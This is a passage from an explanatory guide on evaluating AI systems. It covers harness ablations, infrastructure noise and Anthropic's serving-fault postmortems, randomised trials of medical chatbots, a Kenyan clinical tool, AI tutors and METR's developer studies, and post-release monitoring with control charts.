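A method that needs fewer tests, called ablation, is to start with the full system and remove one component at a time. This can mislead when components interact. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five harness components on 100 questions, using a small model. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure how closely each answer matched the correct one. The full system scored 0.210, and removing one particular component lowered this to 0.142, so that component looked useful. But the best system,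 which had only the tool component, scored 0.284, and adding the other component to it lowered the score to 0.217. Removing one component at a time from the full system would not have tested the best system. With 100 questions, chance may explain part of the differences in score.

Evaluators also need to change only what they mean to test. If they rewrite the instructions when they add a tool, they cannot tell whether the tool or the new wording changed the results. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) avoids this by keeping the core instructions fixed and changing only the list of tools.

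The number of combinations doubles with each extra component, so ten components have 1,024 combinations. A fractional factorial design tests a chosen subset. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses eight of the 16 combinations of four components. Every run has zero, two or four components on. Each component is on in half the runs, and the other components are equally common whether it is on or off. This separates its average effect from theirs and from any interaction between two components. However, the design cannot distinguish an interaction between two of the components from an interaction between the remaining two.

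Testing fewer combinations of settings gives less information about how the settings interact. *TCARD* (2026) screens 15 optional prompt instructions, used three at a time, by testing 21 of the 455 possible combinations. Those 21 prompts contain at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs, so at least 42 pairs never appear together. A screen like this can identify promising instructions, but researchers need a follow-up test to learn how they work together.

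It makes sense to rule out combinations that nobody will use, screen the remaining factors with a small design, and then test every combination of the few factors that matter. Whatever the design, the evaluator should fully test the version that users will get.

### Memory and time limits

An agent that writes and runs programs also depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark with a recommended amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model and harness under six settings, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement.

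Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount cut failures caused by the infrastructure from 5.8% to 2.1%, but had no clear effect on the success rate, because most of the affected attempts would have failed anyway. Raising it further increased the success rate by almost 4 percentage points, as the agent became able to install large packages and run demanding programs.

Such limits can favour one model over another. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large set of packages, which uses up the memory when limits are strict. Others write the necessary mathematics themselves and need much less memory. Memory mattered less on SWE-bench, where having five times as much raised scores by only 1.54 points.

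Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the settings are documented and matched. It also recommends specifying both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the computer stops the program, so that a brief spike in memory use does not end an attempt. For a test in context, the right limits are those of the computers the agent will work on.

### Three serving faults in 2025

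Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how faults in the way the company served its models made some of Claude's replies worse in August and September 2025.

The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long conversations. It initially affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread work between servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted during the incident. Some were affected much more, because later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server. Anthropic began releasing a fix on 4 September.

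The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that used Google's TPU chips. From 25 August, it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some English replies contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some programs had obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault also involved TPUs and was the hardest to find. The models calculated the probability of each token in a 16-bit number format, but the software that prepares programs for the chips converted some operations to 32 bits. Different parts of the calculation could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes disappeared. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed another fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the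 most probable tokens.

That method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain models and numbers of requests processed together. Switching on debugging tools could make the fault appear or disappear. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and may have affected Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic reversed the change for these models in September and switched to an exact method.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The results were also noisy, and a small share of bad replies barely changes an average. If misrouting lowered accuracy from 80% to 60%, overall accuracy would fall by 0.16 points with 0.8% of requests misrouted, and by 3.2 points with 16% misrouted. A 500-question test has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way, so it could easily miss even the larger fall. A user whose whole conversation went to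 the wrong server would face the full 20-point drop.

The faults also overlapped and had different symptoms, which made users' reports confusing, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and added a check for unexpected characters. It said it would run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users and build better tools for investigating complaints.

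### Three product changes in 2026

Complaints returned in March 2026, this time mostly about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the model.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but the company misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. Most users kept the new default, and many complained that Claude seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.

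The second change, on 26 March, was supposed to save time when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, then keep everything that followed. A bug made it delete the reasoning again on every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The bug also used up customers' usage limits faster, because the system had to reprocess text it would normally have stored.

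Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed this bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, so tests that always began a new session could not find it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. Later, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when asked to review the original code with enough surrounding files, while Opus 4.6 did not.

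The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction to the prompt for Claude to use at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in its final reply. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the instruction on 20 April. It says the instruction caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. A test of the instruction in an older prompt might have missed this interaction.

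Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code. Changes that might reduce quality will have a longer trial and reach users gradually.

These are the company's own explanations, and they may be incomplete. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that users also complained about Claude Code passing work to the cheaper Haiku model, which the post-mortem does not discuss. One user said that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. An independent analysis of 6,852 sessions found that Claude had begun doing less research before editing files. This fits Anthropic's account, but it is hard to separate the effects of three overlapping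 changes using records of ordinary work.

OpenAI's Codex team investigated similar complaints about its coding agent and found several smaller faults rather than a single large one (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). It also found gradual changes in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features such as compaction, which shortens the history of a long conversation.

### Repeated and reworded questions

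A system can also have a good average score without answering the same question correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that test the same skill. Each model answered every question six times, without tools or a system prompt.

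If c of the six replies are correct, the chance that four replies drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. A model that gets five of the six right has a single-try accuracy of 83%, but a score of only 5/15, or 33%, on this stricter measure. Multiplying the scores for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 replies are correct.

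The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter family measure, which requires all 16 replies to be correct, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If each reply had an independent 97% chance of being correct, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The actual scores were higher because mistakes clustered on particular questions.

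Across all 18 models in the main comparison, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. Asking again can help only with the second kind. Most wrong answers involved misreading an image, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text and mathematics.

Reasoning effort also changed the ranking. At the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% on the family measure and Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8%. At the low setting, they scored 74.3% and 86.8%, so the gap between them shifted by about 19 points. At that setting, Neon used an average of 787 reasoning tokens per reply, while Astra used 14. Companies count these tokens differently, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the two low settings are not equivalent.

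Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had made at least one earlier model fail, so the scores do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The results also do not show that people are more consistent than models, because the researchers did not test people on repeats or variants. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores.

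The right measure depends on what happens after a mistake. Someone using a chatbot to draft a letter can read the draft and ask for another, so accuracy on a single try may be enough. Software that reads invoices and pays them without human review needs to be right every time. Its buyer should test it several times on the same invoices, and on versions with a different layout or wording.

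## Testing with the people who will use the system

People who use an AI system decide what to tell it, how to read its reply and whether to act on that reply. These decisions can undo a good result or make up for a bad one, but an evaluator who tests only the model, its harness and its settings can't measure their effect. To measure it, the evaluator has to give the system to some people, withhold it from others and compare how they do.

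### Design choices

A randomised trial randomly selects which tasks, people or whole groups get the system. If a hospital lets its staff volunteer instead, the keenest or most skilled may be the ones who use it, and their patients might have done better even without it.

| What chance assigns | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, so that each person does some with the system and some without | Compares people with themselves, so the trial needs fewer of them | People may choose which tasks to submit, and habits learned with the system carry over |
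| Individual users | Simple, and suits members of the public who never meet | Users who do meet may pass on the system's advice |
| Professionals, together with all their patients or clients | Fits the way staff work | Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the trial needs more of them |
| Whole classes, clinics or schools | Keeps the groups apart | One unusual school can sway the result |

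Contamination occurs when people in the comparison group get some of the system's benefit, for example from a colleague who has learned from it. In a hypothetical trial, a tool reduces errors from 20% of cases to 14%. If a quarter of the comparison group's cases get the same benefit, that group's error rate falls to 18.5%, and the measured reduction is 4.5 points instead of 6. Detecting the smaller difference takes about 70% more cases.

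A trial should compare the system with whatever people would otherwise use, such as a search engine. If the people who get the system also get new computers or extra training, the trial measures the combined effect of everything they received.

The choice of outcome, discussed in the section on stating the claim, largely determines the size of the trial. Power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

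n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected rates in the two groups. Suppose a tool reduces both errors in doctors' notes and failed treatments by a sixth. If errors fall from 30% of visits to 25%, about 1,250 visits in each group are enough. If failed treatments fall from 2% to 1.67%, each group needs about 25,400. This is a strong reason to measure the quality of the work, but better work on paper does not always help patients.

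### Chatbots for members of the public

The trial of chatbots mentioned in the first section, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), randomised individual users. It recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that informed their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

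The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a comparison group. The comparison group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the models the full text of the scenarios and asked them the same questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
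|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

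The comparison group's odds of naming a relevant condition (the probability of naming one divided by the probability of not naming one) were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, which puts its rate at roughly 45%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, which participants got right in 43% of cases overall.

Experts can have similar trouble. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

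### Where the information was lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they worked alone and in 69% of their conversations with participants. Participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of their final answers. So about 26 points of the drop occurred during the conversation, and at least 34 points after a model had made a correct suggestion.

To see what went wrong in the conversations, Bean and colleagues read 30 of them. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two people whose scenario was a bleed around the brain both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in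 a dark room. Doctors are trained to ask for details like this because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, a model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Participants then had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

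A small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) suggests a possible reason. Ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kinds of questions patients ask. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the models, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. Ten laypeople, mostly young and European, cannot represent the public, but the result is consistent with the larger trial.

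The gap between 95% and 35% probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list, which favours longer answers, and participants gave short ones. Comparing the chosen courses of action is fairer because every answer was one of five options. The gap on that measure was about 12 points on average, and for Llama 3 it was not statistically significant. The participants were also paid £2.25 to act out a written scenario, whereas someone in real pain might describe it more carefully or might panic.

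### What benchmarks and simulated patients missed

Developers would like to find such problems without recruiting 1,298 people, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted their results.

The first was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. The team selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, and the models usually scored above the 60% pass mark. These scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when they used the same model for the same condition. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

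The team then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which was given a scenario, told to play a patient with no medical knowledge, and had to consult each of the three models. In 300 conversations, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. The simulation therefore reproduced more than half of the average drop in naming conditions, but none of the drop in choosing what to do.

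The simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they either always or never chose the right course of action, while real people's choices varied. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only about 10 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no visible relationship between the two groups' scores. With only ten scenarios per model, the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a moderate relationship, but they give developers little basis for relying on one.

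Replayed conversations have a related weakness, because the recorded users cannot react to the new model. Simulated patients do react, and they are a cheap way to find faults such as the incomplete phone number. Before using them to estimate how often people will succeed, an evaluator should run some of the same cases with real people and compare the results.

The trial's data come from August to October 2024, so the models it tested are now old. Newer models do better on medical benchmarks, but Bean and colleagues warn that this may not help their users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tests newer models, but with scripted and simulated patients, so it cannot settle whether real users would do better. A model that asked everyone with a headache how quickly it came on would recover some of the missing information, but people might still struggle to choose among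 its suggestions. The trial is good evidence that users can fail to benefit from what a model knows, but its percentages may be quite wrong for today's chatbots.

### One tool and two studies in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during a visit. A green mark means the tool has found no problem, a yellow mark comes with advice, and a red mark interrupts the officer with a serious concern. The officer can ignore any of these marks.

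Two studies tested this tool in the same network, one straight after the other. The first was *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) and the second was *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026).

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 30 January to 18 April 2025 | 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
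| Clinicians | 106, randomised within each clinic | 103, randomised |
| Size | 39,849 visits, of which physicians rated 5,666 | 9,691 patients |
| Main outcome | Errors visible in the records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Quality of work | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan about 1.7 times as high |
| Patients, with and without the tool | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better | 2.2% and 2.0% with treatment failure |

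Neither difference in the bottom row is statistically significant. Both studies found that the tool improved the records, but neither showed that it improved patients' health.

The improvement in the records is large, with the 2025 figures implying that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%. However, the physicians who rated the visits saw only the written record, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more, which can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it.

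The ratings were also rather inconsistent. Agreement between two physicians rating the same visit for diagnostic errors was 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models' ratings agreed with the physicians' more closely than the physicians' agreed with each other, but they also showed a larger benefit, with 19% to 22% fewer treatment errors. Clinicians who had spent weeks writing notes to meet one language model's criteria may have learned to write notes that other models rate highly. OpenAI funded the 2025 study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to value the later trial, in which it had no such role.

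The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* goes a little beyond the trial's evidence. An expert panel rated the diagnoses and plans in the notes more highly. But the trial found no significant difference in several decisions it measured separately, including whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics and whether patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real improvement.

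Patients' reports have problems too. Korom and colleagues reached fewer than 40% of patients for the follow-up call. They also found that patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Many patients may have wanted medicine, so a clinic that stopped prescribing unnecessary antibiotics could look worse when judged by how many patients seek care elsewhere.

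### How clinicians used the tool

The effect of a tool like this depends on whether clinicians act on its alerts. In the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians had the tool but little encouragement to use it. They left serious alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote it, and told clinicians how they ranked. The share of visits with unresolved alerts fell to 20%, and treatment errors were 13% lower with the tool.

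Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives because they wanted to test the tool under ordinary conditions. Their experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 92% to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases, so more encouragement might have produced a larger effect.

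Contamination may have hidden some of the benefit. Clinicians with and without the tool worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases, and a fault in the records system briefly gave some of the comparison group access to it. The timing of the two studies is probably a bigger concern. The 2025 study ended four days before the trial began, so some clinicians in the trial's comparison group had probably just used the tool for eleven weeks. Korom and colleagues found that those clinicians improved, with the share of their visits in which the tool's first response was red falling from 45% to 35%. If they kept that improvement, the comparison group was better than clinicians who had never used the tool.

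### When raw and adjusted results disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool group and 94 of 4,654 in the comparison group. The raw odds ratio is therefore

(102 / 4,591) / (94 / 4,560) = 1.08

which slightly favours working without the tool. The trial's main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, which favours the tool, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

This reversal can happen when one group has a larger share of its patients in high-risk clinics than the other. In this invented example, the tool reduces failures in both clinics.

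| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| North clinic | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| South clinic | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The overall rate is higher with the tool because most of the tool's patients went to North clinic, where treatment fails more often. Comparing patients within each clinic and combining the results gives an odds ratio of about 0.75.

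The real trial was uneven in this way. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 of the tool group's patients and 401 of the comparison group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. The trial's statistical model allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians, who also vary in how many patients they see and how often treatment fails. The 2025 study had reduced the problem in advance by giving the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic.

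The adjusted figure is the better estimate. A trial that randomises clinicians has to account for differences between them, so the researchers did not choose this kind of analysis to get a favourable answer. But because the adjustment changed the direction of the estimate, the result depends heavily on the adjustment being right. Agweyu and colleagues report that the results favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because their method pools information across clinics, which pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall one.

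News coverage of the trial can leave readers confused about its results. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but that figure is the decrease in the adjusted odds of failure, not in the number of failures. The University of Birmingham gives only the raw rates, which would lead a reader to conclude that patients did slightly worse with the tool. A report on such a trial should give both figures and explain why they differ.

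The trial can't rule out a small harm or a substantial benefit. The researchers estimate that the tool's effect is between 13 fewer treatment failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They conclude that any benefit is probably modest, but only about 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure, so preventing 13 would be a large benefit. The evidence on the worst outcomes is even weaker, since only 17 patients in the comparison group and 14 in the tool group died or went into hospital. That is too few to show that the tool is safe.

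### Patients who share a clinician

The trial's 9,347 analysed patients carry less information than the same number of unrelated patients would. A careful clinician's patients tend to do well and a careless one's badly, so each further patient of the same clinician adds less that is new. The intracluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike they are. It is 0 if patients of the same clinician are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they all have the same result. With m patients per clinician,

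design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is the factor by which clustering reduces the effective number of patients. Suppose that ρ is 0.02, an invented figure. The trial had about 90 patients per clinician, so the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.02 = 2.78. The 9,347 patients then count as about 3,360 independent patients, and confidence intervals are about 1.7 times as wide as they would be if clustering were ignored.

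Adding patients per clinician does little to fix this. If each of the 103 clinicians saw 180 patients instead of 90, the effective number of patients would rise only from about 3,360 to 4,050. Doubling the number of clinicians would double the effective number. With a correlation of 0.02, a clinician can't count for more than 50 independent patients, however many they see.

When Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial, they assumed a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.006. The width of the published interval suggests that this assumption was about right. But they planned to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, and few tools have an effect that large. Detecting a 23% fall would take about 26,000 independent patients, or 39,000 with a design effect of 1.5. For hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer still, Agweyu and colleagues put the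 number needed at more than 100,000.

Clustering also matters in smaller studies. Most of Bean's participants answered two scenarios, and the main tests treated the 600 answers in each group as independent. If a person's two answers had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be about 1.2, which would not change the main findings.

### Trials of AI tutors

Clustering is usually stronger in schools, because pupils in a class share a teacher and often a level of ability. Two trials from 2026 show how much the results for one kind of product can differ between settings. They report effects in standard deviations, which measure how spread out pupils' scores are. An effect of +0.26 moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

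Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of that size in mathematics among 1,763 pupils at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half of the 48 classes were randomly assigned to use Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Gemini was set up to guide pupils towards answers. Teachers planned each lesson, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. An outside company wrote and ran the tests.

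The 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49. The trial's plan in the AEA RCT Registry assumed a correlation of 0.15 between pupils in the same class. With about 37 pupils per class, that gives a design effect of 6.4, so the 1,763 pupils would provide about as much information as 280 independent pupils, although adjusting for their earlier test scores recovers some of the lost precision. The plan also called for 81 classes, so the trial was smaller than intended.

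The gains were much smaller in Tennessee. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools for two years. Year groups were chosen at random to use Khan Academy, a website for practising mathematics, and its AI tutor Khanmigo in their daily remedial sessions. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the gain expected from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, based on earlier research.

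Almost all the pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. In Sierra Leone, where the teacher built the lesson around the tutor, 69% of pupils used it for at least 12 hours.

Unrestricted help from AI can harm learning. Oreopoulos and Low describe a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance avoided this harm.

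The records of use give some support to the idea that results differed between Sierra Leone and Tennessee because of how teachers used the tutors. But the two trials also differed in the pupils' age, the product, the length of the study and the test. Comparison pupils in Sierra Leone had ordinary lessons, in a country with few qualified teachers, while many of those in Tennessee practised on other mathematics software. The interval for the Sierra Leone effect starts at 0.03, so the true effect there could be as small as the one in Tennessee.

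Neither trial isolates the effect of AI. The pupils in Sierra Leone also got computers, pair work and a new lesson structure, though teachers in both groups had the same training. The Tennessee trial had no third group using Khan Academy without Khanmigo, which would have allowed a direct comparison. A companion experiment by Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggests that a tutor can add some benefit when the software builds it into the practice itself, but the gains on a later test were only marginally significant.

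Both trials also report larger effects for pupils who took part. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers the estimate of 0.14 standard deviations for a pupil who takes part for a full year. Khan founded the company, but this figure is legitimate for a parent whose child will use the program every day. A school district deciding whether to buy the program needs the smaller figure, which includes pupils who leave the remedial sessions or skip practice.

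Estimates of the gain for participants assume that only participants benefited. In Sierra Leone, the gain for pupils who completed 12 hours was 0.38, which is close to the overall gain divided by the share who completed them (0.26 / 0.69). If pupils with eight or ten hours also learned something, dividing this way overstates the benefit of reaching 12.

Pupils in Sierra Leone who started with stronger mathematics gained more, so the tutor may have widened the gap within classes. Google also replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three weeks of the trial, so the result covers both versions. The change was realistic, since schools would get the update too, but it makes the trial hard to repeat.

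### Software developers who would not work without AI

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, randomised tasks in its trials with software developers. Fortune reports that the first trial, in early 2025, involved 16 developers and 246 tasks from projects they were already working on. The developers could use AI for half of the tasks, and most chose the code editor Cursor Pro or Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to save them time, but tasks took 19% longer with it, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

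Many people cited this trial as evidence that AI slows programmers down. It was careful, but it covered a few experienced programmers working on code they knew well, with tools that are now far out of date.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that, with AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real benefit was probably larger.

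Developers had come to depend on AI, and some refused to join the study because they would have had to do half their work without it. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also put people off. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One told METR that he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

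The tasks a developer submits to a trial can greatly change the result. In a hypothetical example, AI cuts five of a developer's tasks from 10 hours each to 9, and five others from 20 hours each to 2. Her total time falls from 150 hours to 55, or by 63%. If she submits only the first five tasks, the trial measures a reduction of 10%.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. Measuring time became harder because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

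METR is considering several changes, and each has a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would prevent developers from holding tasks back, but the work would be less realistic. Having each developer work either always or never with AI would give them less reason to choose tasks selectively, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would have less statistical power. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a while.

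Surveys avoid the problem of recruiting people to work without AI, but they rely on people's own estimates, and the first trial showed how wrong those can be. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, asking how much more value they create with AI and how much faster they work. The answers can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken days by hand, but if they would never have built it without AI, they have not saved those days.

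An organisation that wants a reliable comparison should run its trial while it is introducing the system, when staff are still willing to work without it.

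## Monitoring performance after release

A trial lasts a few months, but the system it tested may stay in use for years while its users, its cases and the software around it keep changing. Monitoring means measuring performance throughout that time. Before release, an organisation should choose the signals it will track, set an alarm limit for each, decide who will do what when a signal crosses its limit, and arrange for people to review a random sample of cases.

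### Choosing signals

Some signals arrive within hours, such as how often the system runs, how often it crashes and what kinds of input it receives. They are weak evidence about accuracy, but they can show that something has broken.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group whose staff have built 17 image-analysis programs for its radiologists. Together, the programs run more than 10,000 times a week. Automated alerts report crashes daily, staff look for trends weekly, and each program has a yearly review that includes its users' opinions.

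Two programs stopped running because of problems that a test of their accuracy would not have detected. One, which traces nerve fibres in brain scans, stopped suddenly because somebody had changed the description attached to the scans, and the hospital's software no longer sent them to the program. The other, a prostate program, stopped for a similar reason after a change in the technical architecture, and the clinic retired it because another model could do the job.

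Measuring accuracy requires checking the system's answers. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) suggests that hospitals track the share of factual errors in a sample of outputs scored by experts. The sample should be random, for the reasons given in the section on test cases. Complaints are also worth reading because they may reveal severe failures that are too rare to appear in a sample, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate because most users never complain.

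### Setting an alarm limit

A weekly error rate goes up and down even when nothing has changed. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends control charts, which hospitals already use to monitor other aspects of care. A control chart plots a measure over time with limits for its normal variation, and a point outside the limits raises an alarm.

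In an invented example, an insurer's assistant normally gets 5% of customers' questions wrong, and staff check 200 randomly chosen replies a week. A common limit is three standard deviations above the expected rate p, where n is the number of cases checked:

limit = p + 3 × √[p(1 − p) / n] = 5% + 3 × 1.54% = 9.6%

So 19 errors in a week (9.5%) would not raise an alarm, but 20 (10%) would. If the assistant had not changed, chance alone would raise an alarm about once in seven years. The formula treats the weekly rate as normally distributed, which is acceptable, according to a textbook from eCampusOntario, if n × p and n × (1 − p) are both at least 5. Here they are 10 and 190.

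Keeping false alarms this rare means that small changes take longer to detect. If the error rate rose to 15%, the chart would almost certainly raise an alarm in the first week. If it rose to 8%, the chance of an alarm would be only 18% each week, and the average wait would be nearly six weeks.

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting changes sooner because it adds up evidence from week to week. The insurer could add each week's errors to a running total, subtract 13 (halfway between the 10 errors expected at 5% and the 16 expected at 8%) and reset the total to zero whenever it became negative. If the alarm went off when the total passed 8, the average wait after a rise to 8% would be between three and four weeks, with no more false alarms than before.

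With 20 independent charts like the first one, the insurer would get a false alarm about every four months. The insurer also needs to distinguish alarms about inputs from alarms about performance. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* used control charts to monitor a program that predicts the results of blood cultures in emergency patients. The share of patients admitted to hospital went outside its control limits, but the program's performance did not.

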